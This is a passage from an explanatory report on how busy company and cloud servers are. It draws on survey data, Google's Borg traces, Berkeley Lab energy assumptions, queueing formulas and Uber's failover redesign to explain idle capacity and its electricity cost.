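For example, suppose a company needs ten servers for two hours a day and two servers for the other 22 hours. It uses 64 of the 240 available server-hours, or 27 percent. If the same work could wait in a queue, it could be spread out to avoid the peak, and three servers could finish it in a little over 21 hours, averaging 89 percent utilization over the day.

Intel's 85 percent figure may overstate CPU utilization. Giri and Vanchi, who worked for Intel, did not explain how the company measured the average, how often, or over what period. They called it "compute utilization," which could mean the share of job slots in use, a measure scheduling systems often track. That share can be higher than CPU utilization if jobs spend time waiting for data. Even so, Intel's utilization was almost certainly far higher than that of a typical business data center.

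Some ordinary companies could use the same approach on a smaller scale. Uptime Institute's *IT sustainability* (2023) recommends scheduling batch jobs for periods when servers have spare capacity. The benefit depends on how much batch work a company has and whether that work can wait.

A fleet like Intel's can also change a survey's average. If 650,000 ordinary servers average 12 percent utilization, adding 65,000 servers at 85 percent raises the average to 18.6 percent. A survey of company servers may therefore give very different results depending on whether it includes a few large engineering firms.

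### Has utilization risen since?

In *Beyond PUE*, Bashroush and Lawrence (2020) of the Uptime Institute gave a higher and more recent figure for server utilization, around 25 percent. They used data from more than 300 data centers that the EU-funded EURECA project had assessed by 2018. They wrote that the cloud and virtualization had helped raise utilization from around 5 percent at the beginning of the 2010s.

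The apparent fivefold increase compares figures from different sources. The 5 percent comes from a 2011 survey of academic literature. The 25 percent comes partly from EURECA's data and partly from the 2016 study for the US government, which modeled electricity use across all types of data centers. Bashroush and Lawrence qualified the 25 percent with "we believe" later in the report. The figure also covers the whole industry, including cloud operators, so it may be too high for enterprise data centers.

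The EURECA data show how much plain and capacity-weighted averages can differ. Servers more than five years old made up 40 percent of machines but only 7 percent of computing capacity. If these servers had run at 5 percent utilization and the newer ones at 30 percent, the plain average would have been 20 percent and the capacity-weighted average 28 percent.

Bashroush and Lawrence also calculated electricity use for several example scenarios. For servers on a company's own premises, they assumed the same six utilization values as NRDC's 2012 study. Readers might mistake these assumptions for findings from the 300 data centers.

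By 2023 Uptime Institute still had no general set of utilization readings. It explained that most data centers had not installed software to collect and combine average utilization, and that its own analyses mostly used assumed CPU values. As evidence that utilization was low, it cited a 2020 survey in which managers chose a range for their servers' average utilization or answered that they did not measure it. Such answers can show what managers believe, but managers without monitoring software can only guess at the average.

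None of these large sets of readings is newer than 2018, and none is a random sample of all companies. IBM's 2012 study came closest because the researchers selected servers at random, but only from data centers whose readings IBM could obtain. Small companies with a few machines in a back room are probably the most underrepresented. These readings therefore don't show how busy the average company server is in 2026.

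Direct measurements give some support to the older estimates. IBM's average for physical servers is at the bottom of NRDC's range and about twice McKinsey's figure, while its average for Linux servers is close to McKinsey's. A true average of 6 percent in one group of companies and 18 percent in another would be consistent with the variation researchers have recorded.

| Source | Machines and period | Interval | Utilization | Main limitation |
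|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Company data centers, reported 2008 | Unclear | 6 percent | Possibly unrepresentative sample |
| NRDC | Earlier publications, reported 2014 | None | 12 to 18 percent | Not a measurement |
| Andrzejak and colleagues | About 1,000 servers, 2001 | 5 minutes | Median below 10 percent in one data center | Unknown share of each data center |
| Computer Economics | Benchmarking data up to 2006 | Unclear | Below 20 percent for nearly 80 percent of UNIX and over 90 percent of Windows servers | No server count |
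| Birke and colleagues | Several thousand servers, 2009–2011 | 15 minutes | 17.8 percent overall, 12.2 percent for physical servers | No Windows servers |
| Birke and colleagues | 90,000 virtual machines on 8,000 hosts, 2012 | 15 minutes | 6 to 9 percent for virtual machines, roughly 9 to 14 percent for hosts by calculation | Only 19 days |
| Zheng and Bohacek | Over 40,000 machines, 2016 | 20 or 30 seconds | Peaks often fairly low, no single average | Only companies considering the cloud |
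| Giri and Vanchi | About 65,000 chip-design servers, reported 2010 | Unclear | 85 percent | One company with mostly batch work |
| Bashroush and Lawrence | Over 300 data centers, up to 2018 | Unclear | About 25 percent | Partly from a model, includes cloud operators |

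## Are the servers of large cloud operators busier?

Large cloud operators probably use their servers more heavily than most companies do, but they still leave much of their capacity idle. Public evidence is limited, and much of it comes from Google. Commercial providers are reluctant to release detailed data, which *A Holistic Analysis of Datacenter Operations* (Versluis, Cetin and colleagues, 2021) attributes to commercial secrecy, privacy law and the lack of any reward for the extra work. The data they do release often cover a short period, with some values disguised.

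### Google's servers in 2007

Barroso and Hölzle (2007), who both worked at Google, published a histogram of CPU utilization for more than 5,000 servers over six months. The servers spent most of their time between 10 and 50 percent utilization. They were rarely completely idle and seldom ran near their maximum. The shape of the histogram varied a good deal between services, but Barroso and Hölzle thought these two observations held generally.

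Company servers differ most clearly from Google's at the low end of utilization. The exponential distribution fitted to IBM's data puts about 43 percent of servers below 10 percent utilization and 51 percent between 10 and 50 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because IBM's researchers averaged each server's utilization over two years, while Google's histogram shows the share of time spent at each level. Still, a server that did nothing for six months would be near zero by either method, and Google seems to have had few such servers.

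This is partly because of how Google builds its services. A large service runs on hundreds of machines, with its data and incoming requests spread over all of them. When demand falls at night, every machine gets a little less work, and none can be switched off because each holds data that someone may ask for. In a company that gives each application its own server, an application with few users leaves that server nearly idle.

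Barroso and Hölzle were mainly interested in electricity and used the histogram to argue for servers whose power draw follows their utilization. Their data do not show how much of the unused capacity Google's own teams had reserved, but two later records do.

### How a full cluster can be mostly idle

Google assigns work to its machines with a system called Borg. *Yet More Google Compute Cluster Trace Data* (Wilkes, 2020) reports that Borg supports almost every Google service, including the company's cloud computing products. A typical Borg cluster has about 10,000 machines. Users submit jobs, each made up of one or more tasks, and state how much processor capacity and memory each task may need. Borg then looks for machines with enough room.

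Google has published a record, or trace, of one cluster of about 12,600 machines over 29 days in May 2011. Reiss, Tumanov and colleagues, in *Heterogeneity and Dynamicity of Clouds at Scale*, compared what users had reserved in that cluster with what their tasks used. At almost any time, running tasks had reserved more than 100 percent of the cluster's CPU capacity and more than 80 percent of its memory. But actual use, averaged hourly, never went above about 60 percent of CPU capacity or about 50 percent of memory.

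These figures are capacity-weighted, but that hardly matters here, since about 93 percent of the machines had the same processor capacity.

A large gap between reserved and used capacity can arise without anyone making a mistake, because a reservation covers a task's expected peak, whereas utilization is an average. Suppose a task needs four cores for one minute of every hour and half a core for the other 59 minutes. Its user is right to reserve four cores, but the task uses only 0.56 cores on average, or 14 percent of the reservation. If every task on a cluster were like this one, the cluster could be fully reserved and, on average, 86 percent idle.

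Some users do reserve too much memory, though. Reiss and colleagues estimated how much each job needed from the highest readings of its tasks, leaving out the most extreme. For every 100 gigabytes reserved, tasks used about 50 on average and needed roughly another 30 at their peaks. They never appeared to need the remaining 20. By this estimate, better guesses by users would have freed less than half of the unused reservation. The estimate is rough because the researchers could not rerun the programs to see how they would perform with less memory.

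Users seem to have chosen their reservations by hand. Reiss and colleagues found that requests clustered at regular intervals, as if people were picking round numbers. *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling*, which includes data from a 2,200-machine cluster at Yahoo, gives more reasons why requests are imprecise. A job's needs vary over time and with the data it processes, and many users create jobs with convenience software that hides what the job will do. Users often accept a default or make a cautious guess at their peak needs. *Quasar* (2014), which describes a cluster management system without reservations, also attributes low utilization to reservations, because users do not necessarily understand what complex software requires.

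### Selling the same capacity twice

An operator can deal with the gap by accepting more reservations than its machines could satisfy at once, which is known as overcommitment. Cluster utilization is the product of two quantities:

utilization = reserved share of capacity × used share of reservations

If an operator never lets users reserve more than 100 percent of its capacity, its utilization can't exceed the share of reserved capacity that they use. To go higher, it has to overcommit or get users to reserve less.

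For example, suppose ten services share 100 cores. Each reserves ten cores and uses three on average, so the machines are fully reserved but 30 percent busy. The operator then accepts batch jobs that reserve another 40 cores and use 20. Reservations now total 140 percent of capacity, and utilization is 50 percent. This works as long as the services don't all need their ten cores at the same moment. If they do, the operator slows down or stops the batch jobs.

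The numbers in this example resemble Google's in 2019. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a second record, which covers eight clusters with 96,400 machines for all of May 2019. Reservations for CPU and memory were consistently well above 100 percent of capacity. High-priority jobs, which include user-facing services, used only around 30 percent of the CPU capacity reserved for them and close to 65 percent of the memory. Low-priority batch jobs used about 20 percent of all capacity.

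If Google had run only the high-priority jobs and never overcommitted, its CPU utilization could not have been much above 30 percent. That would still be higher than the 17.8 percent average of IBM's sample, but not by much. Google's batch jobs alone used a larger share of its capacity than all the work on the average server in IBM's sample did.

Overcommitment is riskier for memory than for CPU. When a machine runs short of processor time, its tasks slow down, but when it runs out of memory, Borg has to stop one of them. For this reason, Google overcommitted CPU more aggressively than memory in 2011. By 2019 it overcommitted both to a similar extent.

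Even at Google, reservations could leave capacity idle while work was waiting to use it. Borg evicts lower-priority tasks to make room for higher-priority ones. In the 2011 record, each task at the lowest priority was evicted at least four times per day of running time on average, nearly always within half a second of another task starting on the same machine. Borg was therefore making room for the new task's reservation before the task had used any of it. After about 30 percent of evictions, the capacity the evicted task had reserved appeared to stay free for the next hour. Some of these tasks could probably have kept running, although the record may have missed short bursts of use.

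Google has also tried to shrink the reservations themselves. A system called Autopilot predicts a job's needs from earlier runs of the same or similar jobs and adjusts its reservation while it runs. Tirmazi and colleagues measured the effect by comparing each reservation with the highest use in a five-minute period:

peak slack = (reserved − highest use) / reserved

A task that reserves ten cores and never uses more than six during the measurement period has a peak slack of 40 percent. Jobs that Autopilot fully controlled had much less slack than jobs whose users set the reservation. For the vast majority, the reduction was more than 25 percent.

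Some companies that aren't cloud operators also overcommit their servers. Uber does so to free machines for less important work without buying more, and it also cuts reservations that are too large. To do this safely, Uber built a system that tracks the CPU utilization of every host and container in real time. Many ordinary companies don't record their average utilization, so they would have to guess how far they could overcommit.

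### Did Google's servers become busier between 2011 and 2019?

Tirmazi and colleagues write in one passage that Google's average utilization rose over the eight years, mostly because it ran more batch work. In another, they write that the share of capacity in use, averaged by the hour over tens of thousands of machines, did not increase significantly. Both could be true if the rise was small. Some of the new batch work also replaced jobs that had run in a lower tier, which Google did not charge its internal users for.

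They also compared individual machines. The median machine's CPU utilization was 20 to 40 percent higher in the 2019 clusters than in the 2011 cluster. But this comparison uses a single five-minute period in the early afternoon of one day, out of almost 9,000 such periods in the month, so it is weaker evidence about average utilization than the hourly readings.

The snapshot is more useful for showing how evenly Google spread its work. In 2019 fewer machines were above 80 percent, and utilization varied less between the machines of a cluster. The highest and lowest cluster medians were still almost 30 percentage points apart. A figure from one Google cluster, including the 2011 record, may therefore not be close to the company's average.

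The clearest change was that Google's clusters received 3.7 times as many jobs in a typical hour as in 2011, though they were about the same size. Tirmazi and colleagues conclude that Borg let internal users place more work on the same machines, so Google had to buy fewer new ones. They still describe average utilization as "relatively low" and list the reasons for it as an open research question.

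In 2019 the largest 1 percent of Google's jobs used 99.2 percent of the CPU time, measured over each job's whole life. Google has enormous computations that can fill gaps between its services, and few ordinary companies have anything similar. Intel's chip-design servers, at a reported 85 percent utilization, show that a company doesn't have to be a cloud operator to have very busy servers if it has enough work that can wait. The kind of work a company runs may matter more than whether it sells computing to others.

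Some of this activity achieved little or nothing, even though the fleet was closely managed. The 2011 record contains 14 million task failures, and 10 million of them came from three jobs whose tasks kept crashing shortly after Borg restarted them. These jobs lasted between about half an hour and five days. Jobs that failed more than ten times per task accounted for about 2 percent of all the memory reserved over the month.

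Google is also only one operator. Microsoft and Alibaba have published records of their own, but Google's two have the advantage of covering the same system eight years apart. *Quasar*, by contrast, claims that most cloud facilities run at very low utilization. The paper presents a system to fix that problem, which was a reason to stress it. Google's utilization could still be well above the average cloud operator's.

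### What changes when a company rents a virtual machine?

A cloud operator's servers can be busier than a company's even when its customers use their rented machines just as lightly. For example, a provider might rent out four-core virtual machines on a 64-core host, each with an average utilization of 8 percent.

With 16 virtual machines, the provider has rented out all 64 cores. About five of them are busy on average, so the host's utilization is also 8 percent, apart from the small amount of work the virtualization software does. If the provider overcommits and puts 32 virtual machines on the host, utilization doubles to 16 percent. It can then run low-priority work of its own on the unused capacity, a practice called harvesting. If that work keeps another 30 percent of the cores busy, the host reaches 46 percent.

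| What runs on the host | Virtual cores rented out | Host utilization | Utilization inside each virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 virtual machines | 64 | 8 percent | 8 percent |
| 32 virtual machines | 128 | 16 percent | 8 percent |
| 32 virtual machines and low-priority work | 128 | 46 percent | 8 percent |

The customer sees 8 percent in all three cases and can't tell from this reading how busy the host is. The provider can see how busy the host is but may know little about what each customer's programs are for. If a company copies a lightly used server into a rented virtual machine of the same size, the virtual machine is as oversized for its job as the server was. The move only gives someone else the chance to use the spare capacity, and a provider that promises a customer exclusive use of its cores gives up most of that chance.

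A company can also combine virtual machines on its own hosts, and many do to some extent. IBM's corporate hosts in 2012 had more virtual processors than physical ones, yet they were still mostly idle. Filling each host would have taken far more virtual machines. A large provider has more virtual machines to combine, and often more low-priority work to add.

Google's published records don't show how large this effect is. In the 2011 record, the company disguised the names of users and jobs and didn't say precisely what the jobs were for, so researchers could not separate any rented virtual machines from Google's own services.

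### Berkeley Lab's assumptions for more recent years

For a more recent comparison, most people turn to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's model of American data centers. Its utilization figures are assumptions that feed an estimate of electricity use, and none of them is an average of readings from a sample of servers. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, set the following values for conventional servers:

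| Type of data center | 2014 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' internal data centers and small sites | 11 percent | 20 percent |
| Colocation | 21 percent | 35 percent |
| Hyperscale | 45 percent | 50 percent |

Colocation sites are multi-tenant data centers, so some of the servers in the second row belong to ordinary companies. The model uses a higher assumed utilization for these servers than for the ones those companies keep on their own premises.

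In this model, hyperscale servers were about four times as busy as internal ones in 2014 and will be two and a half times as busy in 2027. The hyperscale values are plausible given Google's records. They fall near the top of the utilization range in which Google's servers spent most of their time in 2007, and below the hourly maximum of about 60 percent in 2011. The June 2026 update by Smith and colleagues keeps the assumptions for conventional servers but describes the values for enterprise data centers slightly differently.

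The model also implies that average utilization across the country can rise a lot without much change in any one kind of data center. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that hyperscale facilities held 8 percent of servers in 2014 and 25 percent in 2020. Together with colocation, the share rose from 20 to 57 percent. For 2014, this gives a national average of about 15 percent:

0.80 × 11 + 0.12 × 21 + 0.08 × 45 = 14.9 percent

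Average utilization in 2020 is about 27 percent, based on the 2020 server shares and assuming that utilization rose linearly between the values in the table. If utilization in each type of data center had stayed at its 2014 level, the average would still have reached 22.7 percent. About two-thirds of the increase therefore comes from the growing share of servers in colocation and hyperscale buildings. A higher national average is poor evidence that the servers in a company's own data center have become busier.

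AI servers are assumed to run at 80 percent utilization during training, the long computation that produces a model. For inference, the running of the finished model to answer users' requests, the 2024 report assumed 40 percent. Both numbers came from conversations with industry experts, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that there was "little-to-no measured data" to check them against.

For the 2026 update, several experts told the Berkeley Lab team that 40 percent was much too high for inference. Operators have to buy enough servers to meet peak demand, and much of that capacity is idle at other times. Smith and colleagues now assume that inference servers are about as busy as conventional servers in enterprise data centers, reaching 20 percent in 2030, with 30 percent as a high case. They still assume 80 percent for training servers.

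They also expect training to account for roughly 20 percent of AI servers' power draw by 2030. Weighted by those shares, the average utilization of AI servers would be about 32 percent (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20), or 40 percent in the high case. The experts agreed about inference, but Smith and colleagues had no verifiable data to confirm what the experts said. Some of the industry's newest and most expensive servers may be as lightly used as an ordinary company's, for much the same reason.

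## Why do organizations keep so much capacity idle?

Companies keep some capacity idle on purpose, called headroom, mainly so that servers respond quickly and work can continue when a machine fails. Other idle capacity serves no purpose and results from how companies install software and buy hardware. Utilization of 10 percent could reflect either kind of idle capacity, so the amount of waste depends on how much headroom a company needs.

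Barroso and Hölzle argued that Google's servers ran at 10 to 50 percent utilization because of sound design. If a service averaged close to 100 percent, a small rise in traffic or a single fault could overload it, and routine maintenance could interrupt it. They also thought a well-planned service would seldom be completely idle, since that would waste capital. Their argument supports moderate utilization, but not the very low levels in many company data centers.

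### Response time

A task that arrives while a server is busy has to wait, and the waits grow longer as the server gets busier. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from a task's arrival to its completion is:

response time = service time / (1 − utilization)

Service time is how long the task takes once it starts. For a task of 10 milliseconds, the formula gives:

| Utilization | Mean response time |
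|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 milliseconds |
| 50 percent | 20 milliseconds |
| 80 percent | 50 milliseconds |
| 90 percent | 100 milliseconds |
| 95 percent | 200 milliseconds |

In the model, a single processor works on one task at a time, in order of arrival. Tasks arrive at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most tasks are shorter than average and a few are much longer. The server turns no task away, and no user gives up waiting.

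Raising utilization from 10 to 50 percent adds 9 milliseconds to the mean response time, while raising it from 50 to 90 percent adds 80. Response time is therefore a strong reason not to run a server at 90 percent, but a weak reason to keep it at 10. The same holds for the slowest 1 percent of tasks, which in this model take more than 4.6 times the mean. That threshold is 51 milliseconds at 10 percent utilization, 92 at 50 percent and about 460 at 90 percent.

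Real tasks often vary more than the model assumes. USENIX's *Queues and You* gives a more general formula for the average time *W* that a task waits before it starts:

W = S × u / (1 − u) × (Cₐ² + Cₛ²) / 2

*S* is the service time and *u* is utilization. Cₐ and Cₛ measure how irregular the arrivals and the task lengths are, respectively. Each is a standard deviation divided by a mean. If both are 1, adding the service time to *W* gives the simple formula above. If both are zero, tasks of equal length arrive at equal intervals and no task has to wait.

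A server that handles many small requests and an occasional huge report might have a Cₛ of 5. With random arrivals and 20 percent utilization, the average wait for a 10-millisecond task is 10 × 0.25 × 13, or 32.5 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 in the simple model. This helps explain why people in industry repeatedly ask why delays are so high when utilization is so low, as Harchol-Balter and Scully report in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*. Such a server may need a lot of headroom, although running the reports at night or on another machine could be cheaper.

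A server with several processors can run at higher utilization for the same slowdown, because a waiting task can start on whichever processor becomes free first. In *The Case for Full Throttle Computing*, Moreira and Karidis (2010) calculated that a task takes twice as long as it would on an idle server when utilization reaches 50 percent with one processor, or 90 percent with eight. The larger server can do about 14 times as much work (8 × 0.9 / 0.5) at the same response time. Both worked for IBM, which sells large servers, but the result follows from the queueing model. They noted that large servers can cost more per processor, which limits the benefit.

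These formulas use utilization during a period of steady load, such as one busy hour, whereas the usual figures for company servers are averages over months or years. If a company keeps a server at or below 50 percent in its busiest hour, and that hour brings three times the average load, the server averages no more than about 17 percent. Sizing servers for their busiest periods is called peak provisioning. For a service whose users expect an immediate answer, much of the idle capacity between peaks is hard to avoid.

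### Spare capacity for failures

Two equal servers that must each be able to carry the other's load cannot average above 50 percent utilization. If each ran at 60 percent and one failed, the other would face a load of 120 percent of its capacity. For *n* equal servers that must be able to carry the full load after any one fails, the limit is (n − 1) / n, which is 67 percent for three servers and 75 percent for four.

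Cloud customers also keep spare capacity in case of failures. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides each region into Availability Zones, which are separate sites that don't share power. In an example from AWS's *Zonal services*, a company needs six virtual machines for its normal traffic and spreads them over three zones. To prepare for losing one zone, it runs three machines in each, or nine in total, and pays for 50 percent more than its normal traffic requires. According to AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* (2022), the extra capacity shrinks as the number of zones grows. It would be 100 percent with two zones and 33 percent with four.

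Amazon follows this rule for its own services. According to Amazon Builders' Library's *Static stability using Availability Zones*, a service in three zones runs at only 66 percent of the load its engineers have tested it for. Its CPU utilization can be lower than 66 percent. If the tests showed that a service slows down too much above 60 percent CPU, its servers would run at about 40 percent.

A company could also start replacement machines only after a failure. AWS says this costs less but works less well when a whole zone fails. Databases often have a standby instead, a second server that keeps a copy of the data and takes over if the main one fails. If the main server runs at 30 percent utilization and the standby does almost nothing, the pair averages little more than 15 percent.

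Uber, the ride-hailing company, kept half of its server fleet idle so that one region could take over if the other failed. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes two regions, each with enough capacity to serve all of the company's customers worldwide. The fleet had about four million processor cores and an average utilization of around 20 percent. Uber needed the idle half only when a failure moved most cities to the other region at close to peak traffic. Over several years of records, such failures added up to fewer than 20 hours a year, or 0.23 percent of the time.

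Uber could not rely on renting servers only when a region failed, because it would have needed several hundred thousand to a million cores within seconds or minutes. Bansal and colleagues write that no large cloud provider can guarantee that. A company that needs a few dozen cores might have more success renting them on demand.

Uber lets less important services run on the capacity it reserves for critical ones. When a region fails at peak traffic, software stops most of these services so that the critical ones can expand. It restores many of them within an hour on machines that normally run batch jobs, or on rented machines if there are too few of those. Non-production copies of services, such as those used for staging, stay off until the failed region recovers. Before Uber could do this safely, it had to deal with more than 4,000 cases in which a critical service would fail if a less important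 one was missing.

Bansal and colleagues report that Uber removed over one million cores and raised utilization to around 30 percent. In their abstract, they write that capacity fell from 2 times to 1.3 times what normal operation requires, but they still describe 1.3 as a goal in their account of the rollout. Removing one million of four million cores would lower capacity only to 1.5 times the requirement and raise utilization to about 27 percent, so the 30 percent figure may include cuts that Uber had not yet finished.

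Failover capacity only partly explains why Uber's servers sit idle. Without the duplication, the same work would have kept the remaining servers about 40 percent busy. On January 26, 2026, one region took over during a failure of about 17 hours, and its average utilization reached only 50.2 percent. Uber's software moves work off any machine above 75 percent utilization, and because some machines are always busier than others, the average has to stay well below 75 percent.

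### Sharing headroom between workloads

Workloads that share servers need less total headroom because they rarely all peak at once. Suppose a workload needs 10 units of capacity on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If its owner gives it the mean plus three standard deviations, or 40 units, its average utilization is 25 percent.

When a hundred such workloads share servers, their combined mean is 1,000 units. If they are independent, their variances add up, so the combined standard deviation is 10 × √100, or 100 units. By the same rule, they need 1,300 units instead of the 4,000 they would need separately, and utilization is 1,000 / 1,300, or 77 percent.

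The shared servers are also less likely to run out of capacity. If each workload's demand follows an exponential distribution, a workload on its own server needs more than the server's 40 units about 1.8 percent of the time, or 26 minutes a day. The combined demand exceeds the shared servers' 1,300 units about 0.3 percent of the time, or 4 minutes a day.

The gain shrinks quickly if the workloads tend to peak together. With *n* workloads that each have standard deviation *s*, and a correlation *r* between every pair, the combined standard deviation is:

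s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

| Correlation | Combined standard deviation | Capacity needed | Average utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,300 | 77 percent |
| 0.1 | 330 | 1,990 | 50 percent |
| 0.5 | 711 | 3,132 | 32 percent |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 25 percent |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between workloads removes about half of the improvement. At that correlation, utilization can't rise much above 51 percent no matter how many workloads are added. Ten independent workloads would reach the same level.

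Many things can make a company's workloads peak together, such as the start of the working day, the end of the quarter or a virus scan that starts on every machine at midnight. A company can stagger the scans, but not the work that comes due at the end of the quarter. In IBM's data, though, average load was only slightly higher during working hours, so the working day may contribute less to shared peaks than one would expect.

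In a regional failure, all critical services need their reserve capacity at once, so combining Uber's critical services would not have reduced the capacity they needed. Uber saved capacity because it had other work it could stop during one.

Moreira and Karidis also recommended combining applications on large servers so that their peaks average out. They expected some spare capacity to remain even then, and proposed using it for low-priority work.

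### One application per server

Companies often gave each application its own server to isolate it from other software. Rosenblum and Garfinkel (2005), in *Virtual Machine Monitors*, trace this to cheaper hardware and more complex operating systems. The added complexity made systems easier to crash and to break into, so administrators went back to running one application per machine to limit the damage. *Virtualize Everything* (2005) describes another problem, "DLL Hell," in which programs on one machine need conflicting versions of the same software library.

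Werner Vogels of Amazon wrote in ACM Queue in 2008 that one of the main reasons companies had so many servers was that software vendors demanded that their applications run in isolation. Different applications also needed different operating systems. After a merger, the new company sometimes had more servers than the two old companies combined, because it needed extra servers to connect their systems.

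This isolation was useful, but virtual machines can now provide most of it with less hardware. If one application crashes its operating system, the other virtual machines keep running, and a break-in stays within one virtual machine as long as the virtualization software is secure. Rosenblum worked at VMware, which sells virtualization software, but the basic point is not controversial. The original reason for giving a small application its own server, even at 5 percent utilization, therefore often no longer applies.

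Virtualization makes hardware failures more serious. When a host running twenty virtual machines fails, all twenty stop and need space elsewhere. A company that accepted losing one minor server for a day may not accept losing twenty, so it may need a second host that it didn't need before.

### Why consolidation stops early

Even a company that has virtualized everything can have mostly idle hosts. VMware associates the old practice of running one application per server with 5 to 15 percent utilization, but says on an undated web page that many servers still run at only 20 to 25 percent. It blames this partly on oversized virtual machines.

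Memory often limits how many virtual machines a host can run. Suppose a host has 32 cores and 256 gigabytes of memory, and a typical virtual machine on it has 16 gigabytes of memory and two virtual cores that are 8 percent busy. Sixteen of these virtual machines fill the memory but keep only about 2.6 cores busy, or 8 percent of the host's total. Doubling the memory would allow twice as many virtual machines and still leave the processor 84 percent idle.

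Uber's engineers use a formula for this limit. It gives the most CPU capacity they can promise to services, as a multiple of what a host has:

maximum = (memory per host core / memory per service core) × (usable share of memory / usable share of CPU)

Uber's hosts have 8 gigabytes of memory per core, and its services need 4. The company considers 75 percent of the memory and 90 percent of the CPU safe to allocate. Memory therefore limits how far Uber can overcommit CPU to a factor of 8 / 4 × 0.75 / 0.9, or about 1.67, and Uber chose 1.5. If its services needed 8 gigabytes per core, the maximum would be 0.83, and the hosts would run out of memory before services had reserved all the allocatable CPU.

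Virtualization software can somewhat reduce the physical memory that virtual machines need. Rosenblum and Garfinkel describe how thirty virtual machines running the same version of Windows can share one copy of the system's core in memory. The software can also move little-used data from memory to disk, though this slows a virtual machine down if it needs that data again.

Unpredictable demand is another obstacle. In a survey that Vogels cited, 64 percent of chief information officers said that balancing running workloads between servers was a problem. Vogels thought 70 percent utilization was achievable for highly tuned applications that need little besides the processor. For mixed workloads, he considered 40 percent a major success and 50 percent an ideal that companies were still trying to reach.

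### Buying ahead of demand

A company usually has to buy servers before it needs them. Zheng and Bohacek explain that an expansion can require approval from several levels of management and changes to power and cooling, so companies buy extra capacity to avoid repeating the process too often. Virtualization doesn't change this, because the company still has to install the physical capacity first.

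For example, a company might replace its servers every five years and expect its load to grow by 20 percent a year, or about 2.5-fold over that time. If it wants daily peaks to reach 50 percent utilization by the end of the five years, they have to start at about 20 percent. If peaks are twice the average, average utilization rises from 10 percent to 25 percent. If the load doesn't grow, the average stays at 10 percent.

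Slow purchasing also makes people hold on to servers they don't need. Vogels reported that customers of Amazon's cloud had often waited several months for their own IT departments to provide a server. Teams were then unwilling to give the server back, because getting another would take just as long. Government projects often had to buy servers many months before the software was finished, without knowing how much capacity it would need. Amazon was selling an alternative, so Vogels had a reason to stress the problem, but the behavior he described is plausible.

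The people who choose the servers may gain little from buying fewer. NRDC found that in most organizations, the department that manages the data center doesn't pay its electricity bill. That department will get complaints when an application is slow, but perhaps not when a server is far too large.

### Growth in server capacity

Each new generation of servers can do more work, so a company has to put more on each machine just to keep utilization where it was:

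new utilization = old utilization × (old servers replaced per host / capacity of the host compared with an old server)

If a company replaces five servers that each ran at 8 percent utilization with one host that has four times the capacity of a single old server, the host runs at 10 percent. If the host has eight times the capacity, it runs at 5 percent. The company has eliminated four of its five machines in both cases, but in the second its utilization has fallen. In 2008, Vogels believed that utilization was often 5 to 12 percent and was already decreasing as companies bought more powerful servers.

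Small companies are the first to reach the point where they can't reduce their number of hosts any further. Suppose a company's applications keep five cores busy on average, and it needs two hosts so that one can take over if the other fails. With 16 cores per host, average utilization is 16 percent. It falls to 8 percent with 32-core hosts and 4 percent with 64-core hosts. The company could buy smaller hosts instead, provided they have enough memory.

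### Was NRDC's goal of 20 to 30 percent realistic?

NRDC considered average utilization of 20 to 30 percent a realistic short-term goal. This was lower than the 40 percent that Vogels regarded as a major success, and it still left considerable headroom.

Whether a company can reach NRDC's goal depends partly on how many hosts it has. Suppose each host must stay at or below 70 percent at the busiest time of day, even after another host has failed, and average load is half of peak load. The highest possible average is then 17.5 percent with two hosts (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5), 23 percent with three, and 30 percent with seven. By this estimate, most companies with three or more hosts could reach the goal, but a small company with two could not. A company that had just bought servers for five years of growth would also miss it for a while.

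Uber's experience doesn't necessarily show that the goal was too optimistic. Uber, a very large company, took around two years and changed thousands of services to raise utilization from about 20 to 30 percent, but it started at the bottom of NRDC's range and was reducing its protection against the loss of an entire region. A company at 8 percent with many single-application servers can make its first gains more easily by switching off comatose servers and combining lightly used ones, without reducing its failover capacity.

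Raising utilization can save a lot of money, because most of a server's cost doesn't depend on how busy it is. Moreira and Karidis estimated that a kilowatt of computing equipment in a typical American data center cost 26 cents an hour when idle and 33 cents when fully used, including the building, hardware and labor. If the cost rises evenly between those values, a unit of work costs about 65 percent less at 30 percent utilization than at 10 percent. But for a critical service, one serious outage could cost more than years of spare capacity.

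A utilization target works better as a fleet average than as a minimum for each server. If a company required every server to reach 20 percent, it would have to add work to the servers whose spare capacity protects its most important services. With a fleet average, it could leave those servers at 10 percent and raise utilization on servers that don't need their spare capacity.

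## How much electricity does a lightly used server draw?

A server at 10 percent utilization can draw anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent of its full power, depending on its age and settings. Most of this is idle power, the electricity a server draws whenever it is switched on, even if it is doing no work. Running an extra program on a lightly used server therefore adds fairly little to the electricity bill and may barely register on a power meter.

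### Barroso and Hölzle's argument

In 2007 Barroso and Hölzle pointed out that servers spent most of their time at the utilization levels where they were least efficient. Google's servers mostly ran between 10 and 50 percent utilization, but even a server designed to save energy drew about half its full power while doing virtually nothing. A simple model of this assumes that power rises in a straight line from idle to full load:

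P(u) = P_idle + (P_max − P_idle) × u

A server's power draw can be estimated as *P_idle* + (*P_max* − *P_idle*) × *u*, where *P_idle* is the power at zero utilization, *P_max* is the power at full load, and *u* is utilization. If idle power is half of the maximum, a server at 10 percent utilization draws 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 percent of full power. It does 10 percent of the work for 55 percent of the electricity, so its efficiency is 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18 percent of what it would be at full load.

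Energy proportionality is the degree to which a server's power draw rises and falls in step with its utilization. A perfectly proportional server would draw nothing when idle and be equally efficient at every load. Barroso and Hölzle also considered a less extreme goal, a server that idles at 10 percent of full power. The straight-line model gives the following values for both kinds of server:

| Utilization | Power, idle at 50 percent | Efficiency relative to full load | Power, idle at 10 percent | Efficiency relative to full load |
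|---|---|---|---|---|
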